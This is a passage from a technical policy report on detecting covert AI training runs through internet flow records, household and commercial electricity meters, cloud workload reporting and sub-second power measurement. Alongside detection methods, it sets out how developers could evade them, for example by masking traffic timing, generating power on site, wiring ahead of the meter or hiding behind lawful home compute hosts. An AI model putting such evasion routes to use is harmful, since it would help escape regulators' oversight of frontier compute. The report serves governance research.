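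Fibre customers upload even more, an average of 94.1 GB a month. OpenVault's *1Q26 data shows 87.4% delta as fiber upstream average tops 100 GB* (2026) gives average upload speeds of 556 Mbit/s on fibre and 43 Mbit/s on cable. An 18.6 GB upload would take four and a half minutes on fibre and almost an hour on cable. This kind of training needs the faster connection, so a home taking part would probably have fibre, where heavy uploading is most common.

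Estimating a false-alarm rate requires knowing how many individual households have a ratio near 1. Averages don't show this, and OpenVault's reports don't include it. The closest figure is the share of subscribers above 5 TB, which is 0.23%, or 2,300 per million. This group grew by 34% in a year.

Lawful training can pass all three tests. A group of hospitals might train a small diagnostic model together without moving patient records, and their traffic would have the same rhythm as that of a covert run. The size of the exchange does not reveal the size of the model unless the observer also knows how the update is encoded. An observer who knows that 14 machines use ring all-reduce can calculate from 18.6 GB per exchange that the update is 10 GB. An update of that size could come from a model with 2.5 billion parameters at 32 bits per number, or from one with about 360 billion parameters using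 Covenant-72B's compression. Even if the observer knew the model's size, they would still need to know how much data it processes to calculate the run's total FLOP.

### Experiments on related traffic

The closest laboratory test is in *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, by Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues. They set up federated learning with one small Nvidia computer as the server and two smaller ones as clients. The clients trained an image classifier and a model that recognises human movements. For comparison, the same equipment ran inference with a third model, which detects objects in pictures. An observer on the same local network recorded the size, timing and direction of packets but could not read their content.

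Oyaniyi and colleagues used these records to calculate features such as the ratio of upload to download and the duration of each segment. One classifier distinguished learning from inference, and another divided learning into four phases: downloading the model, training it locally, uploading the update and evaluating the result. The first classified every case correctly. The second was right 95.9% of the time and mostly confused downloading with evaluation, which produces similar traffic. Accuracy was above 97% in a further test that included clients that were not synchronized.

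This is good evidence that encrypted training traffic has recognisable phases, but it provides little evidence about how often a detector would flag innocent households. The classifier only had to distinguish learning from inference, and the reported test included no streaming, backups or video calls. It may also have learned to tell the models apart, since the inference task used a different model from the two learning tasks. The clients communicated with a server, so the experiment did not test the links between participants in a ring.

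Research on cryptocurrency mining has done more to distinguish suspect traffic from innocent traffic. Miners, like covert trainers, run hardware continuously and exchange encrypted messages with distant machines. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019) compared miners' traffic with that of Office, Skype and YouTube. Detection worked best for Bytecoin, Monero and Bitcoin when the traffic did not pass through a virtual private network. Miners send much less data than the computers that store a currency's full transaction history, so their messages are hard to pick out from other encrypted traffic. Training exchanges are far larger, and their size should make them easier to find.

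*CryptoCatch* (2026) uses flow-level data, which is closer to what a provider holds. Its classifier scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. The system then contacts the suspected mining server and checks whether it answers in a known mining protocol. This check reduced the false-positive rate from what the paper describes as an industry average of around 30% to below 5%.

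A detector for covert training would have trouble copying that step, because mining servers use a few public protocols and accept connections from strangers, while a private training run need not do either. Even 5% would be too high for screening the public. If 5% is the share of innocent lines that raise an alarm, a million innocent lines would produce 50,000 alarms.

### Runs split between cloud providers

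A cloud company has better information than an internet provider, because it also knows which chips a customer rents and for how long. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that this information is enough to catch most attempts to divide a training run between accounts or companies. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each verifies its customers' identities and measures their workloads, and that they report large workloads to one another or to a regulator. It also assumes that developers want to finish within about 18 months, since a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

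One method for detecting training has two stages. In the first, the provider compares each workload with limits on total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. It classifies a workload that exceeds all three limits as training, and one that exceeds only one or two as potential training. The limit on total operations is well below the legal threshold, for example 10^24 instead of 10^26, so that it also catches the parts of a divided run.

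In the second stage, a program looks for workloads from the same customer that might be parts of one larger workload. It adds up the operations of workloads that run one after another, and of workloads that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data. The program flags the customer for inspection if a total exceeds the legal threshold or the combined speed is high enough for frontier training.

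Much depends on how low the data limit is. Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by "few orders of magnitude" for safety. INTELLECT-1 shows what this means in practice, if we apply the rule to its own size:

10 billion parameters × 2 bytes × 93,000 steps ≈ 1,900 TB

930 exchanges × 18.6 GB ≈ 17 TB actually sent per machine

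INTELLECT-1's traffic would be nine times a limit set at 1/1,000 of the full volume (1.9 TB), but just under a limit set at 1/100 (19 TB).

Seferis and Fist give two further reasons for confidence. A normal training run exchanges hardly any data with the outside world, so a workload that looks like training and also communicates with another site is suspicious in itself. The parts of a run also exchange data at regular intervals. Seferis and Fist say the method fails in one case, when the parts of a run need almost no contact. Some researchers have trained specialised sub-models separately and combined them at the end, though only at small scale.

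The paper reports no experiment, and some of its reassurances are out of date. It describes low-communication training as proven only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers, but Covenant-72B, a model 72 times as large, has since been trained this way. Seferis and Fist also accept a high number of false alarms because few customers can afford frontier training. That is reasonable at 10^26 FLOP, but many more customers could afford training at the MIRI draft's much lower limit of 10^24. Their method also cannot detect a developer who buys the chips and installs them in rented rooms.

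### Doubts about monitoring internet traffic

The most detailed assessment covering developers with their own hardware is Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which simulates training runs split between sites with no more computing power than 16 H100s each, the size at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring. Rahman, who works at MIRI, rates traffic monitoring by internet providers "very low" in effectiveness against both states and other developers, and does not recommend it. He ranks chip registries and whistleblower programmes much higher.

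He reasons that encryption leaves only traffic volume and routing to analyse, and that neither has to be conspicuous. In his simulation, sites that each use less than 40 Mbit/s can together exceed 10^25 FLOP. The average American household has an upload speed of 57 Mbit/s and a download speed of 310 Mbit/s. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a similar claim by another researcher, Ansari, that low-communication training can make a site's bandwidth profile indistinguishable from that of non-AI work.

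The comparison with household speeds makes covert training look harder to detect than it is, because most households use very little of their connection's capacity. A site that used 40 Mbit/s around the clock would transfer about 13 TB a month, 18 times the total for OpenVault's average cable household. That would be unusual on a residential street but may be unremarkable in a business park, which is also a more likely place for 16 H100s.

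Reducing traffic also raises hardware costs. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP within two years takes about $31 million of hardware if each site has a 100 Mbit/s connection, and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. These figures come from a model fitted to experiments with at most 16 participants and 16 billion parameters, so the larger estimates are uncertain.

The coincidence test depends on how many sites a run uses. In his simulations, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two, which gives an observer a single pair of lines to compare, and it is common for two offices to exchange data regularly. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 34 sites, and one of 10^26 FLOP needs more than 4,700. Larger runs would therefore produce matching bursts on many more lines, but an observer would have to see enough of those lines to detect the pattern.

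Detection becomes harder when the developer expects to be watched. Rahman thinks concealment favours the evader, although he says more research is needed. Kryś and colleagues also consider it "likely possible" to mask communication patterns. Seferis and Fist argue that disguise can only add activity. This is true of the computation, and some data must still travel between the sites, but the argument does not extend to the timing of the traffic, on which the regularity and coincidence tests depend. Those tests are likely to work better against careless developers than against determined ones.

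Treaty designers seem to expect little from this kind of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten found cyber or signals intelligence, the category closest to traffic analysis, in only two of the eight proposals they compared. They did not estimate how small a site such intelligence could detect.

### What a field test would have to measure

Neither the optimists nor the sceptics have tested a detector on ordinary internet lines. To measure the hit rate, researchers would have to run low-communication training over real connections from several providers and use only the flow records those providers normally keep. They would need runs with two sites and with twenty, and runs where sites exchange data directly and through a storage service. In some runs, participants should try to hide the training, because a hit rate measured only on cooperative participants would be too high.

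Coverage also needs testing. If the participating providers serve half of all lines and the sites are spread at random, an observer would see both ends of a two-site run only a quarter of the time. In a twenty-site run, the observer would see about ten sites on average, which is enough for the coincidence test.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a much larger sample. It should include businesses that replicate storage and people who share files, because a sample of typical households would understate the rate. If researchers tested 300,000 lines with no covert training and got no alarms, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the detector would still raise 1,000 false alarms in a country with 100 million lines.

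## Step changes in household electricity use

Electricity companies already meter the homes they supply, so a regulator looking for accelerators in houses would rarely need new equipment. A server training a model draws several times as much power as the rest of the household, so the meter records a step change, which is a sudden and lasting shift in consumption. Unlike network traffic, the step appears even when all the chips are in one building and exchange no data outside it.

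### How much a server adds to a home

American homes bought an average of 863 kWh a month in 2024, according to the State of Nebraska's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, which reproduces federal statistics for 143 million residential customers. That is an average draw of just under 1.2 kW. The average varies widely by state. The 2022 figures in the federal Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does an American home use?* work out at 0.7 kW in Hawaii and 1.7 kW in Louisiana.

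NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum power draw of 10.2 kW for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, but training draws less. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) measured one of these servers at a median of 7.9 kW while training a Llama model and a peak of 8.4 kW in a stress test. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues combined those measurements with data from another operator's servers and found that even demanding training averages no more than 76% of the rated maximum. A regulator should therefore look for a step of about 8 kW, nearly seven times the average home's consumption.

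One such server running for 90 days performs about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the MIRI draft would allow without approval. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need 40 houses with one server each for 90 days, or ten houses for a year.

Consumer graphics cards do less work than H100s for the same electricity. An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card rated at 450 watts, has roughly a sixth of an H100's peak speed in the arithmetic used for training. A home rig with eight of them would draw about 4 kW, including the rest of the computer, and do the work of one or two H100s. The 10^24 run would then need around 240 homes instead of 40, and the step in each home's electricity use would be smaller. At the upper end, the start-up SPAN has designed an outdoor cabinet for houses that holds 16 professional graphics cards and draws 12.5 kW. Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*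 calculates that the cabinet uses as much energy in three days as an average household does in a month.

Many houses could supply this much power. A SPAN executive told Scientific American that most newer single-family homes in the United States have 200-amp connections but use only about 80 amps at their peak. Two eight-GPU H100 servers at 7.9 kW each would add 66 amps. In principle, such a house could run 16 H100s without a larger connection, and the electricity company might learn of them only from the meter.

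All this electricity ends up as heat. A server drawing 7.9 kW warms a house as much as five portable heaters, and in summer an air conditioner might need another 2 or 3 kW to remove the heat. In winter, if the house has ordinary electric heaters, their thermostats turn them down as the server warms the rooms, and on a cold day total consumption may hardly change. A run that started in January could then look on the meter like heating that was left on after winter.

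### What interval meters record

An interval meter records how much energy a home takes from the grid in each period, typically 15, 30 or 60 minutes. A reading of 8 kWh for an hour could mean a steady 8 kW, or 16 kW for half the hour and nothing for the rest. The readings do not identify the appliance, and they are too far apart to show the second-by-second changes in power during training.

Roughly three-quarters of American homes had a smart meter by 2022, and most of these meters could record use at such intervals. Nearly every home in Italy and Sweden has one, but only a small share of German homes do. Older meters are read perhaps once a month. Monthly readings would still show a sevenfold rise in consumption, but not whether the load ran through the night.

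Electricity companies commonly keep meter readings for a year or more because they need them for billing and billing disputes. A regulator might therefore still find the step change in the readings after the network flow records are gone.

### A change detector worked through

The cumulative sum is a standard way to find a lasting shift in a noisy series. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed their normal level:

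S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the average power in hour t, m is the home's normal level, and the allowance k is how far a reading may exceed m before it counts. The total S starts at zero, rises in hours when consumption is above m + k and falls in hours when it is below. Without the max in the formula, a week of low consumption could make S negative and delay a later alarm. The detector raises the alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

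Suppose m = 1.2 kW, k = 1 and h = 10, and someone switches on a server at its full rating of 10.2 kW. Each reading is then 11.4 kW, because the household continues to use its own 1.2 kW.

Hour 1: 0 + 11.4 − 1.2 − 1 = 9.2

Hour 2: 9.2 + 11.4 − 1.2 − 1 = 18.4, which is above 10

The detector raises the alarm after two hourly readings. The same calculation gives the delay for other loads.

| New load | Power | Energy per day | Hourly readings before the alarm |
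|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RTX 4090 cards | 4 kW | 96 kWh | 4 |
| Eight H100s, measured in training | 7.9 kW | 190 kWh | 2 |
| Eight H100s, rated maximum | 10.2 kW | 245 kWh | 2 |
| SPAN's cabinet | 12.5 kW | 300 kWh | 1 |
| Electric car, charging for three hours | 10 kW | 30 kWh | 2 |

The car triggers the alarm as quickly as a server does. After three hours of charging, S is 27. It then falls by only 1 an hour, so it stays above the threshold for most of the following day. If the owner charges the car for three hours every night, S rises by 27 and falls by 21 each day, so it never returns to zero.

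Hot weather can also trigger the alarm at these settings. EPRINC, an energy research foundation, puts average summer household consumption on the Gulf Coast at 1,530 kWh a month, or 2.1 kW. The total S keeps growing in any home that averages more than m + k, here 2.2 kW, so a Gulf Coast family with slightly above-average consumption would set off the alarm every summer. A workable detector would base m on the same home's past consumption at the same hour and a similar outdoor temperature.

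A slower detector also helps. Training lasts for weeks, so the alarm doesn't have to sound within two hours. With k = 4 and h = 100, a server drawing 7.9 kW adds 3.9 to the total each hour and sets off the alarm after 26 readings. The car adds only 18 in three hours, and the total returns to zero within five hours of unplugging. However, the detector can no longer find the rig with eight graphics cards, because its 4 kW load doesn't exceed the allowance.

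The lowest hourly reading of each day distinguishes continuous loads from car charging more directly. In most homes consumption falls to a few hundred watts, usually at night. A car does not change that, because it draws nothing for most of the day, but a server keeps the minimum at 8 kW or more. Daily totals differ just as clearly, since three hours of charging at 10 kW adds 30 kWh and a constant 10 kW load adds 240 kWh. A rule such as "minimum above 3 kW on 14 days in a row" would flag every continuous load in the table but not the car.

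Such a rule still has gaps. If someone rents an empty house and turns on the server the day the supply starts, the company has no earlier usage to compare with, although the daily minimum would still be high. Solar panels reduce what a home buys from the grid, but a typical rooftop system produces perhaps 35 kWh on an average day, too little to hide 190 kWh. Stealing electricity hides the use more effectively. Some miners and cannabis growers connect their equipment ahead of the meter, so their bills look normal, and the company can find them only by comparing the energy entering a street with the total recorded by that street's meters.

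### Innocent causes of a lasting step

Weather-related loads are the largest group. *How does your electric usage compare?*, a newspaper guide to EIA's figures, attributes 17% of household electricity to air conditioning, 15% to space heating and 14% to water heating. Roughly one American home in seven uses a heat pump as its main heating. The pump usually draws a few kilowatts, but many have a backup electric heater of 10 kW or more for very cold days. In a long cold spell, such a home's minimum daily power draw can stay high for a week. Unlike a server's consumption, the home's follows the temperature, so a detector with several months of readings and a weather record should be able to exclude most heat pumps.

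Electric cars are common enough to cause too many false positives in the simple detector. Americans bought about 1.3 million battery-electric cars in 2024. If each had gone to a different home with a charger, almost 1 home in 100 would have shown a new step in electricity use that year. Looking for a step in the daily minimum instead excludes nearly all of these homes.

Indoor cannabis growing is harder to distinguish from a server. Growers typically run their lamps for 12 hours a day while the plants flower and for up to 18 hours while they are young. Ten 1,000-watt lamps raise consumption by 10 kW, about as much as a server does, but it drops again when the lamps go off. If a grower runs two rooms on opposite schedules, the load looks nearly flat. A few plants for personal use, which many American states allow, need only one or two lamps. There seems to be no reliable count of larger home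 growers.

Cryptocurrency mining resembles training most closely. A modern Bitcoin machine draws around 3.5 kW without interruption, so three of them produce the same flat step as a server at its rated maximum. Large miners, however, respond to electricity prices. *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets* (Majumder and Aravena, 2024) examined Texas firms with individual loads of up to 700 MW and found that temperature and electricity prices were the main influences on their consumption. Short-term changes in the currency's value did not directly correlate with consumption. A miner that stops for an expensive hour loses only that hour's income, while a pause at one site in a synchronous training run holds up all the others. Consumption that continues through price spikes is therefore weak evidence against mining at a commercial site.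 It is little use as evidence in a house, because most household customers pay a fixed price and have no reason to stop during a spike.

### Homes that host accelerators lawfully

Several companies now want to put accelerators in ordinary homes, so a regulator looking for covert ones would also find legitimate ones. In April, SPAN (2026) announced cabinets called XFRA nodes, with Nvidia as a partner. Each node uses spare capacity in a home's electrical connection, and the homeowner gets cheap electricity and internet access in return. pv magazine's *Span and Nvidia to develop AI data centers in your backyard* (2026) reports that SPAN's electrical panel manages the nodes "as always-on loads". Run this way, they would give the home a high daily minimum in electricity use, as a covert server does.

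Few homes have these nodes so far. Fortune reports prototypes in Northern California, and SPAN planned to install nodes in 100 new homes in the American Southwest in autumn 2026, totalling about 1.2 MW. From 2027 the company wants to add more than 1 GW of capacity a year. At 12.5 kW per home, 1 GW would mean 80,000 homes a year, 2,000 times the 40 houses needed for a hidden 10^24 FLOP training run. A start-up's plans are an unreliable forecast, but even a hundredth of that number would be 800 homes a year, 20 times as many as the hidden run would use.

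Sunrun, a large American supplier of home solar panels and batteries, started a similar programme in July. It pays homeowners to host compute nodes, sells the capacity for inference and describes its 1.1 million customers as possible hosts (Sunrun, 2026). In September it extended its partnership with SPAN to newly built neighbourhoods (Corbit, 2026, *Sunrun and SPAN Bring AI Compute Infrastructure to New Home Communities*). Sunrun installs its nodes in homes with solar panels and batteries, where meter readings are harder to interpret because a battery can shift consumption from one hour to another.

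A regulator could ask both companies for their customers' addresses and remove those homes from the list of suspects. This would work less well for Akash Network, an online marketplace where people rent out computing power. Its Homenode service, part of a wider programme called Starcluster, is meant for home operators, small shared sites and owners of former mining hardware, according to Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices*. Participants install software on a computer they already own, so no electrician or builder has a record of it. Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, describes the service as built for inference and lists the first cards accepted, including the RTX 4090 and 5090, but doesn't give the number of participating homes. Someone with one card would add less than 1 kW and probably go unnoticed, but a former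 miner with a garage full of cards would use enough electricity to be noticed.

Removing known hosts from the list could also help a covert developer hide. The companies sell their home nodes for inference rather than training because chips in separate houses exchange data much more slowly than chips in a data centre. Low-communication training makes this less of an obstacle, and a node's graphics cards can do both training and inference. A covert developer might rent capacity on many nodes or use a house's existing host agreement as cover for a private server. Neither the homeowner nor the electricity company could tell what the machine was computing.

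### What utilities have achieved against mining

Electricity companies have looked for hidden cryptocurrency miners for years, mainly because these miners pay household prices for industrial amounts of power or do not pay at all. Russia has the clearest example of a detector that works from meter data. www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025) reports that researchers at South Ural State University developed a method of forecasting a customer's consumption, and a smart meter that uses the method to warn the supplier of probable miners. The university claims an accuracy of 98%. According to Saidzhon Tavarov, one of the researchers, some customers with household contracts connect loads of up to 200 kW.

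Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so if 1 home in 1,000 mines cryptocurrency, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. The article gives neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. Even if the Russian detector correctly classified 98% of homes that mine and 98% of those that don't, only about one alarm in 21 would be correct at that rate of mining. A 200 kW load in a house is also far easier to detect than one server, because it uses about as much power as 170 average American homes.

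Academic work on unusual household consumption reports similar numbers. *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for IIoT Smart Metering Networks* (2025), a review, lists a 2016 detector with a 94% detection rate on data from an Irish smart-meter trial, and two later ones with accuracies of about 99.6% on other datasets. These detectors looked for manipulated or abnormal consumption in general, and none had to distinguish a cryptocurrency miner from a heat pump. The review lists the lack of platforms for generating realistic data among the field's main difficulties. This problem would be worse for covert training, because there are no confirmed cases to learn from.

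Comparable hit and error figures for indoor growing do not seem to be public. Police and electricity companies have used high consumption as a lead for decades, but a list of successful raids does not show how many innocent households used as much electricity or how many growers used less.

Police can correctly identify a large hidden electrical load but mistake its purpose, even when several kinds of evidence suggest the same explanation. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit that they believed was a cannabis farm. They had noticed wiring, ventilation ducts and visitors at all hours, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside, they found about 100 machines mining Bitcoin with stolen electricity.

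Detecting a step change is easier than determining whether a hidden training run caused it. Even if a detector used weather records, daily minimums and the addresses of lawful hosts, and flagged only 1 innocent home in 10,000, applying it to 143 million American homes would produce a list of about 14,300 addresses. At most 40 of them would belong to the hidden run. No published study shows that such a low false-alarm rate is achievable.

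### Joining meter data with traffic data

*Crypto-Hotwire* (2021), which examined illegal cryptocurrency mining at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, is the closest example of a study using both network and electricity records. The researchers found dozens of attempts to mine Monero on the university's computers. They aimed to derive a pattern for detecting such mining from traffic and energy consumption, and measured its costs and gains in laboratory experiments. The university controlled both its network and its electricity supply, so it did not need an internet provider and an electricity company to share records about the same address.

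Mining is a poor model for a joint test of network traffic and electricity use, however, because miners send so little data that most of the evidence is in the electricity. Training across several houses leaves large traces in both. *Are you secretly training AI?* (Cankaya, 2024) argues that a developer can mask individual signs of training but will struggle to mask heat, power and network activity together. This theoretical essay presents no data and deals with very large facilities such as xAI's Colossus rather than houses.

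For low-communication training, a joint test could check whether a house's power use falls each time its internet traffic rises, as well as whether it has a high electricity bill and heavy traffic. In INTELLECT-1's global run, the machines stopped computing for about eight minutes in every 46 while they exchanged updates. If a server's power fell from 7.9 kW to 2 kW during that pause, a 15-minute meter reading containing the whole pause would drop to about 4.8 kW, while the internet provider would record a burst of 19 GB in each direction. Few innocent activities would make power fall every time traffic rises. Hourly readings would mostly hide the dips, because every hour contains at least part of a pause, and a developer could remove them by overlapping computing with communication. Nobody appears to have tried this test on real meter and flow records.

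### Larger loads among commercial customers

A covert developer may find commercial premises more convenient than a house, and one server is much less conspicuous there. The State of Nebraska's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* covers 19.5 million American commercial customers, who use an average of 6,207 kWh a month, equivalent to a constant load of 8.5 kW. A server with eight H100s would roughly double that load, but so might a new oven in a bakery or a new cold room in a shop. A site with 16 H100s would use only about three times the average, including the business's own consumption.

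Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the point at which larger sites stand out. The sign in power monitoring is a high load that stays flat day and night, since most commercial buildings use much less outside working hours. Many customers other than data centres also have this flat profile.

| Site | Continuous load | Customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock work, of which the United States has millions |
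| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges, supermarkets with extensive refrigeration |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large university campuses |

An electricity company certainly notices a 10 MW load, but it cannot tell from the size alone what the customer does. The load could be cryptocurrency mining, for example. By 2024, federal statisticians had identified 137 mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW.

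The 320 chips of a 10^24 run fall between the first two rows of the table, so the run would be hard to find in commercial meter data whether the developer kept the chips together or split them up. An owner can also avoid the meter by generating power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward at any scale, and expect it to attract less suspicion if policies that encourage data centres to generate their own power make it normal. On a residential street, neighbours would complain about a generator running day and night, but on an industrial estate it might pass for backup power.

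## What faster power measurement adds

An interval meter can show that a building has taken on a large, flat load, but a Bitcoin mine or a cold store produces much the same readings. A meter that takes several readings a second can also show whether the load rises and falls the way a training run's power draw does.

### The iteration cadence

In a large training run, all the accelerators compute in step. They run a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and then a backward pass, which yields the gradient. Both passes are mostly arithmetic and draw a lot of power. Power drops during all-reduce because the chips have little to compute until the summed gradients arrive. This rhythm, called the iteration cadence, is about one cycle a second, or 1 hertz (Hz), in large synchronous runs.

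*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks, puts the drop in power during each exchange at 80% for a single H100. A job on 50,000 chips might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW. The drop across a whole site may be smaller. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) used published measurements to arrive at an average drop of about 30%, with the high-power phase lasting 55% to 80% of each cycle. Even at 30%, power use by the 320 chips of a 10^24 FLOP run, drawing 700 watts each, would swing by about 67 kW.

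Engineers know this rhythm well because it causes them trouble. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues) describes large power swings in jobs that use tens of thousands of chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) explains that the swings of individual chips add up across the data centre when one job occupies most of it. Ko and Zhu worry that such swings could set off oscillations in the electricity grid.

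### Why a 15-minute reading erases the rhythm

Suppose a site draws 100 kW for 0.7 seconds of every one-second cycle and 70 kW for the remaining 0.3 seconds.

0.7 × 100 kW + 0.3 × 70 kW = 91 kW on average

A 15-minute reading averages 900 of these cycles, so every reading is 91 kW. A site with 91 kW of electric heaters would have the same record.

For a rhythm of frequency f and a meter that averages over τ seconds, the share of the swing that survives is:

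|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

When power draw swings at 1 Hz, averaging each reading over half a second leaves 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second removes it entirely, because each reading covers exactly one cycle. Averaging over 15 minutes leaves at most 1/2,800 of the swing.

A meter also needs at least two readings per cycle to show a rhythm reliably, so readings 15 minutes apart can show only cycles longer than half an hour. INTELLECT-1's 46-minute cycle is just long enough, but a one-second cycle is far too short.

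### A model of a data centre's power

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector for a single meter on a site's electricity supply, such as a sensor clamped around the incoming cable. The regulator would own the meter and so would not have to trust the operator's hardware or staff. Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real site with many chips, so they generated artificial ones, starting from Ko and Zhu's model of training.

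In the model, cycle number i lasts:

T_i = 1 ÷ [f₀ × g_i × (1 + ξ_i)]

Here f₀ is the run's basic cadence, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and ξ_i is a random variation of about 10% that differs from cycle to cycle. The term g_i, which Kimpson and colleagues added, drifts slowly from a starting value of 1 and tends to return to it. Real runs drift because every chip waits for the slowest one, so a single overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours.

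Within each cycle, power stays near its peak during computation and falls by about 30% during communication, with some random variation in both phases.

For comparison, Kimpson and colleagues simulated the same site with inference in place of the main training run. A chatbot server adds and removes users' requests at every step, so they assumed its power fluctuates strongly but at no fixed frequency. In both simulations, the main job accounts for 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The detector therefore has to pick out one dominant training run from a background that already contains weak rhythms from the smaller runs.

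### How the detector follows a drifting rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method that engineers developed for passive sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. A simple test would look for one frequency that stands out over the whole recording, but if the cadence drifts, its energy spreads over many frequencies and none stands out.

The program first turns the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency over time. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the fluctuation in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. A steady cadence appears as a straight line across the frames, and a drifting one appears as a wavy line.

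Next, it compares each value with the others in the same frame:

L(k, j) = ln[S(k, j) ÷ median of frame j]

S(k, j) is the strength of the fluctuation at frequency k in frame j. An L of 3 means that the fluctuation at this frequency is about 20 times as strong as the typical one in its frame. Because each frequency is compared only with others in the same frame, a gradual change in the site's total load does not look like a rhythm.

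The program then searches for the best path through the spectrogram, choosing one frequency in each frame. The score is:

V = (1/N) × max { Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| }

N is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j, and λ is a penalty, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. The first sum is high if the path stays on strong frequencies. The second sum subtracts 1 for every step of 0.0625 Hz that the path moves between frames. Without this penalty, the path could jump to the strongest frequency in every frame and get a high score from pure noise.

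The following invented example has three frames and three frequencies.

| Frequency | L in frame 1 | L in frame 2 | L in frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9375 Hz | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.0625 Hz | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A path that stays at 1 Hz scores (0.2 + 2.8 + 3.2) ÷ 3 = 2.07. A path that starts at 0.9375 Hz and then moves up one step scores (3.0 + 2.8 + 3.2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 2.67. The second path scores higher because its first value, 3.0 instead of 0.2, more than offsets the 1-point penalty for moving.

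With 23 frequencies and 36 frames, there are about 10^49 possible paths, too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm moves from frame to frame, keeping only the best path to each frequency. It finds the exact maximum with about 18,500 comparisons.

Any recording has some best path, even one without a rhythm, so the detector needs a threshold v:

probability that V > v when the site runs only its declared work = 1%

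Kimpson and colleagues found this value, about 0.91, by scoring simulated inference sites. One inference recording they show as an example scored 0.73.

### Detection rates and the meter they require

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Viterbi detector found every training run in five-minute recordings when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz (standard deviation). Its lowest detection rate was 96%, at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A fixed-frequency test found 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

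These figures give a likelihood ratio of 96 or more for training against inference. The estimate is rough because Kimpson and colleagues used only 200 inference recordings and set the threshold so that at most two of them triggered a false alarm. The actual false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere between about 0.3% and 3.6%.

A rate of 1% per recording would also produce about three false alarms a day at every inference site, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the results from successive periods. They compared each period's score with those of 5,000 inference recordings and calculated p, roughly the share of those recordings that scored at least as high. The test multiplies together the values of 1 ÷ (2√p) from successive periods and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

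A middling score, with p = 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.71. A score above all 5,000 multiplies it by 35, and two in a row multiply it by about 1,250. A run with a strong rhythm could therefore trigger the alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days of innocent operation, the test raised three false alarms.

The meter must take at least 2 readings a second, and each reading must average over no more than 0.5 seconds. The hit rate fell to 0.33 with one reading a second, and was 0.32 with 20 readings a second that each averaged over a full second. At exactly 2 readings a second, the faster cadences appear at a false, lower frequency, which the detector can still follow. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. If an operator has installed equipment to shield the grid from these power swings, the meter must also be on the chips'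 side of that equipment.

The measurement needs at least two readings per second. That is modest for an industrial instrument but 1,800 times the rate of a 15-minute interval meter, so someone would have to fit a new meter at each address. Fast measurement is therefore better suited to checking a site already under suspicion than to screening millions of homes.

Deliberate disguise lowers the hit rate in several of the studies of power measurement, and it generally costs the developer extra computation.

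### Measurements nearer the chip

The facility study is a simulation, but researchers have tested similar ideas on real chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings a second, while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did one of 25 other tasks. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and it was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

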